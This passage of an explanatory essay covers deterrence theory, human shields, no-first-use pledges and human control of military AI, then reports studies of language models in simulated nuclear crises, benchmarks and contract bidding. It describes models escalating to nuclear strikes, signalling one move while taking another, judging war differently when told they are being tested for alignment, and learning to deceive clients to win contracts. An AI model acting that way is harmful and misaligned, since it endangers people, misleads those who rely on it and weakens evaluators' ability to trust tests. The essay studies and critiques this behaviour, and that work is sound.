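A moral constraint can also make a threat hard to believe. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. Its rival would probably detect a bluff, so the nation has to mean the threat. A sincere threat would very likely work, and the harm it threatens is not much greater than the harm it prevents. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

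Most people think it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. A man who plans a murder and fails only because the victim dies of a heart attack first seems as bad as a murderer. A conditional plan, such as killing a neighbour if he delivers another insult, seems little better.

Kavka argues that deterrent intentions are different because their purpose is to prevent the situation in which the person would have to act, and they influence other people even if nobody ever acts on them. If an intention will very probably prevent a catastrophe and brings only a small risk of doing wrong, it can be right to form it.

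A good and rational person can't form the intention to retaliate, however, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. Kavka calls such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". To form the intention, they would have to become someone worse, for instance by undergoing a re-education programme that makes them value revenge over innocent lives. Kavka thinks it would sometimes be right to try to corrupt oneself like this. He also suggests that we would most admire someone who sincerely tried and failed.

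Kavka mentions that the defender could instead make the threat credible by handing the decision to a vengeful person or to a machine that retaliates automatically. With a machine, the defender would not have to change character, but would still have arranged for innocent people to die if deterrence failed.

Philosophers have answered Kavka in incompatible ways. Anthony Kenny held that intending to use nuclear weapons is wrong because using them would be. As McMahan (1985) sets out this argument in *Deterrence and Deontology*, using nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence has to threaten would be wrong, intending a wrong is itself wrong, and credible deterrence requires intending to use them that way. McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks this is a poor argument against it. He finds it odd, for example, to object that the policy corrupts the leaders who run it, when its main victims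 would be the people killed if it failed.

Some defenders of deterrence reject the third step because leaders might be bluffing or undecided about what they would do. McMahan replies that the defenders would have to show that an actual government's policy rests on a bluff or on indecision, not just that it could. He saw no sign of either in the United States under Reagan.

David Gauthier took the opposite view from Kenny in 1984, arguing that if adopting a deterrent policy is rational, then carrying out the retaliation it calls for is rational too, even though the same act would be irrational in any other context. He revised his theory in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). According to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, the revised theory still counts keeping assurances to cooperate as rational, but no longer counts carrying out such threats as rational.

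Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agrees with Kavka about the imaginary case. Forming the intention to retaliate and retaliating are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. But Lewis thinks the case has nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. After a nuclear attack, a commander wouldn't know how much of the country was left, how many weapons the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so nobody could be sure that retaliation would achieve only revenge. A commander could therefore intend to strike back only if it was right, and only as far as it was right. Lewis says this limited intention provides "deterrence galore", because even a strike aimed only at the enemy's unfired weapons would do terrible damage.

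Kavka and Kenny suspected that deterrence would still depend on an implicit all-out threat behind the limited one. Lewis answered that a limited threat would be frightening enough even in the worst case, and that an enemy could never be sure the response would stay limited.

His answer resembles the result for Ann, who could keep an equal peace without her full power to retaliate. But it depends on a factual judgement he made about a superpower with an enormous arsenal. The answer is harder to apply to Kavka's example of a small country that deters invasion by being ready to resist suicidally, because the country may have no milder response that would frighten a much stronger neighbour.

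### How enemies use the laws of war

McMahan describes the two main limits that armies accept when they respect the laws of war. An attack must not do harm out of proportion to the good it aims at, and it must not deliberately target people who aren't fighting. An enemy can exploit these limits by moving civilians next to its weapons until a strike would break the rules. This rules out the strike by making it more dangerous, just as the robot's opponent rules out a move by standing closer to raise the risk of contact.

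A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions bans the use of human shields. An army whose enemy breaks the ban still has its duties to civilians under the protocol, so the limit constrains only the side that obeys.

Human shields have sometimes stopped attacks. In May 1995, after NATO bombed an ammunition depot, Bosnian Serb forces seized several hundred UN peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO stopped its air strikes. In November 2006, Israel warned a militant commander in Gaza that it was about to bomb his house. Hundreds of Palestinians gathered there, and Israel called off the strike.

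In other cases, shields have only delayed an attack or failed to prevent it. NATO began a much larger bombing campaign in Bosnia in late August 1995, after the UN had moved its exposed peacekeepers out of reach. Islamic State held many civilians among its fighters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Iraqi forces and their allies took the city anyway, after nine months of fighting in which thousands of civilians died.

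These well-known cases can't show how often the tactic works, because armies seldom publish the strikes they decided against, and fighters may stay among civilians for other reasons, such as living there. The tactic can also benefit the enemy when it fails to stop the attack, because civilian deaths reduce support for the attacker at home and abroad. In Bosnia, NATO regained its freedom to strike once the people at risk had left, which suggests that getting people out of danger can solve the problem without relaxing the rule.

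### When restraint makes a rival safer to live with

The rival discussed so far wants to take something, but one that is mainly afraid may behave quite differently. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response makes the first feel less safe too.

Suppose that two states lose nothing if neither attacks, a state that strikes first loses 10 points, and a state that waits and is struck loses 30. A state does better by striking only if its rival is more than one-third likely to attack. Each believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is simply aggressive, so on that basis each should wait. But each also sees a 20 per cent chance that a peaceful rival would attack out of fear. That raises the total risk to 36 per cent (20 per cent plus a fifth of the remaining 80), which gives both a reason to strike. In *The Reciprocal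 Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined whether fears can multiply in this way even between rational players.

If one state visibly can't strike first, its rival can safely wait, which makes the restrained state safer too. Similarly, in the earlier deer hunt, ruling out the selfish choice for one hunter helped both. A one-sided limit can therefore benefit the state that accepts it, provided that state can still hit back after an attack. Against an aggressive rival, the same limit hurts the state, because it loses 30 points when it could have lost only 10 by striking first.

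### The dispute over no-first-use pledges

States have argued over this choice for decades. A state with a no-first-use policy promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. The policy doesn't limit how the state retaliates against such an attack, but the state gives up the threat of a nuclear response to a conventional invasion or a chemical or biological attack.

China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first in 1964, the Soviet Union in 1982 and India in 1999 (Tannenwald, 2019, *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy*). Russia dropped the Soviet pledge in 1993, as its conventional forces declined. Pakistan, whose army is much smaller than India's, has refused to make one. States with stronger conventional forces tend to see little disadvantage in the pledge, since they expect to win a war fought without nuclear weapons. China is an exception, because it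 made its pledge while its army was still weak.

Tannenwald wants the United States to adopt the policy. She argues that Russian or Chinese leaders who fear a disarming first strike may feel pushed to use their own weapons early in a crisis. She also doubts that a threat to start a nuclear war for an ally is credible, given the harm such a war would do to the United States. The Defense Department defends "calculated ambiguity", arguing that adversaries who can't tell which actions would bring a nuclear response will be more careful about all of them.

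The effect of a nuclear no-first-use pledge on deterrence depends largely on whether adversaries believe it. Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied how adversaries saw the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges. Adversaries believed a pledge only if relations were already fairly good or the pledging state had no means of striking them first, and both conditions are rare.

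An adversary that doesn't believe the pledge won't be reassured by it, but it won't feel free to invade either. This weakens both the case for a pledge and one of the objections to it. Even so, a pledge could worry US allies. The opinion article *The Dangers of Nuclear Virtue Signaling* (2021), in Defense One, warns that an American pledge would divide NATO, and Tannenwald reports that the Obama administration held back in 2016 largely because European and Asian allies objected.

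Tannenwald agrees that a promise alone isn't enough and asks for changes to the weapons as well. When she wrote, China and India stored their warheads separately from their missiles. That made a sudden first strike harder and gave the promise some physical backing.

That backing now looks weaker. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) summarises findings by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that China has put some missiles on higher alert and is developing the ability to launch on warning of an attack. China may therefore be moving away from the strictest reading of its pledge. India had an estimated 12 warheads regularly on missiles in January 2026, up from none a year earlier. Such changes can make it harder for an enemy to destroy a state's weapons before the state can retaliate, but they also make the state look readier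 to strike first.

A treaty could at least make such limits mutual. In its *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), China's foreign ministry called on all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to renounce first use and negotiate a mutual agreement. The conference ended without a consensus document. Even under a mutual pledge, states with weaker conventional forces would give up more.

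### Does human control hand a rival the advantage?

Requiring people to approve military decisions raises a similar problem because approval takes time. Suppose an automated system needs one minute to find a mobile missile launcher and fire at it, and human review adds four minutes. If launchers move every three minutes, the side with human review misses all of them, while a rival without it hits some. Military planners who expect this may want to drop the review before the rival does.

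The disadvantage is much smaller where decisions are already slow. The same four minutes add about 1 per cent to an operation that takes six hours to plan. There may be no time for review when shooting down an incoming missile, and for decades ships have carried guns that can do this automatically. A state can allow such defences and still require a person to decide whether to start a war.

Speed can also be a danger. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A machine of the sort Kavka describes, built to retaliate without asking anyone, might have started a war that night. (Whether current language models show more restraint in a crisis is something researchers have tested in simulations.)

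A state has less need to hurry if its weapons can survive an attack. With missiles on hidden submarines, it can still retaliate hours or days later, so an enemy gains little by being a few minutes faster. This argument applies to nuclear retaliation, but much less to an army whose drones keep losing to quicker ones.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). When Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI more broadly in Shenzhen two years later, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

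US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement between Trump and Xi on 20 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two different versions from him: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version is broader and would cover a drone choosing its next target, where review causes the most delay. Under the second, the drone could choose that target without review once a person had approved the operation.

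Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. His claim is easier to accept for the narrow version of the agreement, since launching a major operation is rarely a matter of seconds. The claim also depends on both sides keeping to the limit. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

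A requirement for human approval would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look just like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Even if both sides kept a person in the process, that person might have only ten seconds to approve a list of a hundred targets. A state that gave its officers time to think would still be slower than a rival that required only a signature.

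## What happened when restrained language models met aggressive ones in simulated nuclear crises?

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of three language models that led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. It lost every open-ended game it played against the others, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes the tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

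No rule stopped GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons. Its restraint was a tendency rather than a safety constraint in the strict sense, though Payne suspects that safety training produced it.

### How the tournament worked

GPT-5.2's opponents were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 329 turns. In each game, one model led Alpha, which had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other led Beta, which had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

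On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over. Each could look back at how well its opponent's recent signals and actions had matched.

The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs. The models read only descriptions of the rungs, while the program used a number for each rung to calculate the score. The table shows some of the rungs. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield, and strategic ones are for targets such as cities.

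| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return to the starting positions |
| 80 | Major conventional operations |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons |
| 450 | Limited nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
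| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war, including attacks on cities |

The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. Territory was zero-sum, so a model that repeatedly chose the milder action generally kept losing territory. A lead of 5 points ended the game; otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won. Threats numbered 850 and 950 scored only as much as an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

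Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. The program told only that model that the change was an accident.

### Four defeats without a deadline

In open-ended games, which could last 40 turns, GPT-5.2 usually announced modest steps and then took them. Its median peak across these games was rung 175. It lost three games to Claude and one to Gemini.

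On turn 10 of one game, GPT-5.2 identified the problem, writing that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but it did not change its approach. On turn 13 of another, Claude chose a limited nuclear strike while GPT-5.2 announced only that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude wrote that its opponents "consistently back down when faced with nuclear reality" and went on to win.

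Alpha held 57 per cent of the two sides' nuclear power, and GPT-5.2 led the weaker side, Beta, in at least one of the games it lost. Payne stresses that GPT-5.2 lost despite having nuclear superiority, but that wasn't true of every loss. When GPT-5.2 led Alpha, its larger arsenal gave it little leverage because its opponent didn't expect it to use the weapons.

Claude was much harder to predict. Below 200 on the ladder, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of cases. On turn 40 of one game against GPT-5.2, it signalled 175 and chose 850.

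GPT-5.2's game against a copy of itself ran for the full 40 turns. Neither side went above 125, and one slowly lost ground but finished only 0.48 points behind. The game was close to a stalemate and one of the most peaceful in the tournament. When Claude played a copy of itself, one side ordered several nuclear strikes on turn 5, and the game ended on turn 7.

### How a deadline changed GPT-5.2

The other games had a limit of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 beat Claude in all three of their deadline games and Gemini in three of five. The median of the highest rung it reached in each game rose to 900.

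In one 12-turn standoff between Claude and GPT-5.2, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and wrote that its rival's "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright, swinging the score by almost nine points.

The game that Payne reports in most detail was a 20-turn crisis between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The briefing told each model that defeat would destroy its government. By turn 8, Gemini was writing that the nuclear threshold had been crossed. On turn 13, GPT-5.2 noted that the time pressure and the threat to its survival might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. The last three turns went like this:

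| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's chosen action | What took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1000, after an accident |

On turn 18, GPT-5.2 threatened to use nuclear weapons but carried out only conventional operations. Gemini then predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold on turn 19 as well. But GPT-5.2, which was behind on territory, ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program moved the order up three rungs to all-out nuclear war, and Gemini lost.

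Payne says that GPT-5.2 turned its reputation for restraint into a weapon, but he leaves open whether it planned the surprise. The reasons he quotes from turn 19 concern the lost territory and the approaching deadline, with no mention of fooling Gemini.

### What the accidents did to the results

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in one other game, again by accident. It had chosen 950, the final warning, and the program moved this up one rung. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself, but Gemini did once, on turn 4 of a game in which, according to the briefing, an enemy first strike was imminent.

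Both accidents fell on the last turn of a game that GPT-5.2 won. Payne doesn't say whether the actions it chose would have won anyway, so the accidents may have improved its record. They did raise its escalation figures. Replacing the two accidental 1000s with the 725 and 950 that GPT-5.2 chose lowers the median from 900 to about 790. That is still more than four times the figure for open-ended games, so the change in its behaviour doesn't depend on the accidents.

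A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. The accidents affected 46 turns, and Payne counts the resulting actions as the models' own behaviour in the charts.

The most widely quoted figure is also easy to misread. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that they threatened to. Payne's paper gives 95 per cent for tactical use and 95 per cent for nuclear signalling by both sides. But it counts any action at rung 450 or above as use, including the threats at 850 and 950, so a game could count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a weapon. The figure is also a share of games,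 each of which had many turns. According to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model chose an action at or above a tactical strike on at most 11 per cent of its turns.

### Did restraint invite the aggression?

States usually want others to believe their threats. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 earned the wrong sort of credibility, because opponents expected it to hold back and so treated escalation as safe. In a shorter account of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), he writes that opponents "learned to trust its passivity".

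Some of his figures don't fit this well. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible in 51 per cent of their assessments, the highest of the three models. But that average combines 67 per cent in the deadline games with 43 per cent in the open-ended games, slightly below Claude's 46. GPT-5.2 also made 241 conditional threats in the tournament, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to act on them. Claude called it a systematic bluffer. Its opponents may have been exploiting its empty threats as much as its honest restraint, and making fewer empty threats could remedy the first problem.

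The scoring is a bigger problem for Payne's argument. The player that chose the milder action lost territory whatever its opponent expected, just as an agent that always holds loses to one that always advances. GPT-5.2 could therefore have lost all four games even if its opponents had ignored its reputation. The models' written reasoning is some evidence that they considered its reputation, but those stated reasons may not have driven their choices. A better test would be to hide GPT-5.2's past moves from some opponents and see whether they escalated less.

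### Safety training, deadlines and other explanations

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. If people prefer diplomatic answers, the model may learn to avoid escalation even in a game where escalation wins. On this account, GPT-5.2 would still escalate after this training, but only under more pressure. The training may also explain why GPT-5.2, when under pressure, tried to keep its strikes away from cities.

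Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Claude and Gemini also had safety training, yet both escalated readily. The three models differ in many other ways, and the tournament didn't compare versions of one model with more and less safety training, so it can't show that a safety constraint caused GPT-5.2's defeats.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a different explanation for the models' aggression. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear war games, point out that the classic writings on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. A model that learned from these texts would have seen much less about backing down. (They describe Payne as blaming human feedback for escalation, but he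 uses it to explain restraint.)

Their explanation fits one of the study's oddest results. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight rungs for concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Even GPT-5.2, which let itself be pushed back for dozens of turns, never offered a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions.

The effect of deadlines is also uncertain. All six of GPT-5.2's wins in its 12 games against other models came in games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the games also had different stories. The open-ended ones were about alliances and shifts in world power, while one deadline briefing included the claim that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and another included the phrase "all options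 must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to this language.

One scenario helps a little to separate the two explanations. In a race for mineral deposits, the briefing had nothing about nuclear weapons or national survival, only the rule that the side with more territory on turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 won both of these games, reaching 450 in one and 725 in the other. On the last turn of its game against Claude, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline was enforced. These results suggest that the deadline mattered, but a proper test would run every scenario with and without one.

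skyresearch, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, adds that no people played the same games. Without them, the study can't show that the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than human players would have been under the same rules.

### Was losing the worse result?

Payne's scoring counts the accidental all-out nuclear attacks as victories for GPT-5.2. The program tracked territory and damage to each side's forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score, so a government that cared about those deaths might well prefer the outcomes of GPT-5.2's four defeats to those of its six wins.

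The earlier example of a threat that leaves something to chance shows how large the difference can be. The disputed territory was worth 20 points to the defender, and each side would lose 1,000 in an all-out war. In Payne's game, a final warning at 950 had at least a 5 per cent chance of becoming all-out war, because any accident pushed it to the top of the ladder. The defender would therefore lose at least 50 points on average by giving the warning, so it would do better to let the territory go, even if the warning always made the opponent give way.

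GPT-5.2's restraint was not necessarily good strategy, because the model lost territory and Claude still used nuclear weapons against it. Restraint helped only when both sides showed it, as in the game between two copies of GPT-5.2. A mutual limit also worked better than a one-sided one in the game between Ann and Ben.

Payne's game also gave a model little reason to make peace. A real government can trade a concession for a ceasefire or an ally's help, but in the game a concession only gave points to the opponent. A fairer test of whether restraint is worthwhile would subtract a large penalty from the score if either side used nuclear weapons.

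### Earlier war games, and newer ones

Language models had escalated in earlier simulations. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario.

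Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may behave very differently in another. Studies published in August 2026 tested GPT-5.2 again under other conditions, so they support this conclusion better than 21 games could.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the questions about crises, each model advised a real country and could recommend anything from no escalation to a nuclear strike. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's combined rate of threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points.

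Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found the opposite with the same model, GPT-5.2. The model advised a country on the last move of a ten-round game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, the opponent couldn't retaliate, and the instructions said that the leadership expected to win. In one version the country was so far ahead that it would have won without a strike, but GPT-5.2 still launched one in all 30 of its English runs.

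| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 appearances (its game against itself counts twice) |
| Payne, with a deadline | Reached 450 or above in 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues, policy advice | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers |
| Touchent, last move, already winning | Launched in 30 of 30 English runs |

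These rates measure different things, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. Touchent's result also complicates Payne's account, in which GPT-5.2 escalates because it faces certain defeat, since in Touchent's version it was winning. The lack of any possible retaliation, the instruction to win, or it being the last round may have mattered, but Touchent didn't vary these separately.

Other models were more restrained in Touchent's game, and some behaved differently depending on the language. When its side was already winning, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Sonnet's rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent told it to reason only in English, but was 37 per cent when the same English prompt was used with an instruction to reason in Japanese.

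A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer all five times to only 47 per cent of the crisis questions. For 21 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is another reason to be cautious about Payne's individual games, since a second run of the same game might have gone differently.

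A model may also hold back because it knows it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a full-scale war. Their average answer was 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. When Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the decisions of 17 models without the added sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included.

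## Do honest and cooperative agents lose to agents that deceive or defect?

Honest and cooperative agents usually lose to cheats that they can't recognise and won't meet again. They can do better than cheats if they find one another, or if cheats lose future business. The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on the idea that cooperative agents can do better by finding one another.

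### Cooperating only with one's own kind

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier described an agent he called a constrained maximiser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), this agent does its part in a fair arrangement that benefits everyone, as long as it expects the others to do theirs. With anyone else, it acts like a straightforward maximiser, which always does whatever benefits it most.

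Ann and Ben could keep cooperating by threatening to defect in later rounds. Gauthier's agent, the constrained maximiser, cooperates even in a single meeting, where nobody can punish it afterwards. If players in one round of Ann and Ben's game can see each other's types, two constrained maximisers cooperate and get 3 each, while any other pair defects and gets 1 each. The constrained type never does worse and sometimes does better, so Gauthier concludes that a rational agent would choose to be a constrained maximiser.

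Real agents misjudge each other. Suppose that a share r of the population is constrained. Two constrained agents recognise each other with probability p and cooperate; otherwise both defect. A constrained agent mistakes an unconstrained one for its own kind with probability q, and then gets 0 while the other gets 5. The averages are

constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

unconstrained: 1 + 4rq

Constraint therefore pays when p/q is greater than (1 + 3r)/(2r).

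| Share of constrained agents, r | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 |

If half the population is constrained, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constrained agents average 1.7 and the others average 1.4. If the others get better at passing for constrained agents and q rises to 0.4, constrained agents fall behind, averaging 1.6 to the others' 1.8. An agent that cooperates with everybody has p and q both equal to 1, so it always does worse than a defector.

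Constrained agents do worst when they are rare, because they seldom meet each other. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, they do better than unconstrained agents only if they make up more than 20 per cent of the population. If successful types spread, a constrained group that starts at 15 per cent will die out, while one that starts at 25 per cent will take over.

In the game of Chicken, a driver known to give way lost the bridge every time. A constrained maximiser, however, benefits from being known as one, because others also know that it will defect against anyone it expects to cheat.

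### Objections to Gauthier

Some critics doubt that agents can recognise each other's dispositions well enough. This matters because, in the example, an unconstrained agent gains 4 points each time it passes for a constrained one, so it has a strong incentive to learn to do so.

Others point out that a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it isn't rational, a problem familiar from nuclear threats. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Claudia and Laura have made promises to each other. Claudia has already kept hers, so Laura has nothing more to gain by keeping her own.

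This second objection is less of a problem for someone designing a machine. The designer chooses the machine's policy before it meets anyone, and can build in a habit of keeping agreements whether or not philosophers would call each act rational. It is still difficult to prove to others that the machine has this habit.

Gauthier's theory also gives a strong agent no reason to spare a weak one that has nothing to offer, though it may explain why useful partners deal fairly with each other. By 2013, Gauthier had moved away from constrained maximisation.

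### Cooperative language models among defectors

Before he ran the simulated nuclear crises, Kenneth Payne tested language models in the prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments with the same payoffs. Most began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every agent played every other. The strategies that scored best then gained copies and the worst lost them, and the tournament continued for five phases.

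Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the language models were told this. The table shows the results for the newer pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini cooperated | GPT-4o mini copies at the end | Gemini cooperated | Gemini copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 3 | 85.2% | 2 |
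| 25% | 87.1% | 2 | 76.8% | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 0 | 2.2% | 16 |

GPT-4o mini did well by cooperating when matches were long. In a tournament where matches were likely to end after one round, it cooperated even more and died out by the third phase. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75 per cent chance of ending but still chose to cooperate, to build trust in case the game went on.

Retaliating more readily wouldn't have helped it survive. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, died out in the same phase. The match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the next round had a weight of only 0.25. Cooperation needs a weight of at least 0.5 even when Ann can retaliate fully. The other survivor was a suspicious version of tit for tat that opens by defecting. In matches this short, a cooperator needs to know its partner's type before the first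 move, as Gauthier's agent does.

Gemini's victory lowered the survivors' scores. Almost all of them were defecting, so they earned about 1 point per round, whereas cooperators would have earned 3.

In another tournament, three language models played a statistical program and an agent that moved at random, and each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model, cooperating again in 63 per cent of cases after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Claude finished with five, Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three. Forgiveness wasn't a serious handicap here, although Gemini, the least forgiving of the three, did best.

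Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could be luck. The collapse in the shortest matches is much clearer, but newer models might not repeat GPT-4o mini's mistake.

### Winning contracts with false claims

An agent can defect without lying. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied lying directly by having language models bid for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and picked a winner based only on what the bidders said. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the private descriptions, counted false claims.

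After one session, each bidder read the transcript, worked out what had gone wrong and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results when nobody had told the bidders whether they could deceive.

| Model | Won before | Won after | Turns with deception before | Turns with deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
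| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

After the revision, all six models won more and deceived more, but this doesn't show that deception caused the wins. The revised bidders may simply have become more persuasive. Before the revision, the models made false claims in at least 84 per cent of sessions and still lost nearly every time. In a separate test without revision, explicit permission to deceive raised the share of deceptive turns for every model, yet no model's win rate rose by more than 4 percentage points.

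Other bidders revised their instructions with guidance towards honesty. Some did very well, and Gemini won every contest. Ying and colleagues present this as evidence that honesty can win with enough rhetorical effort. By their own count, however, the "honest" Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders that had revised without guidance. The two models deceived in fewer turns but made more false claims in those turns. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how a truthful bidder would do.

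The researchers also tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine new ones. Bidders that had revised their strategies towards deception did better. Qwen won all nine with a deceptive strategy and the equivalent of six with an "honest" one. This is probably because a bidder can make the same false promise to any client, while a true selling point depends on what the bidder can actually do. Nine scenarios are too few to measure the difference precisely.

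The design also removed the main advantage of honesty. Each contest ended when the client chose a winner, so clients never found out when a winner couldn't do the work. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation.

### When a good name pays

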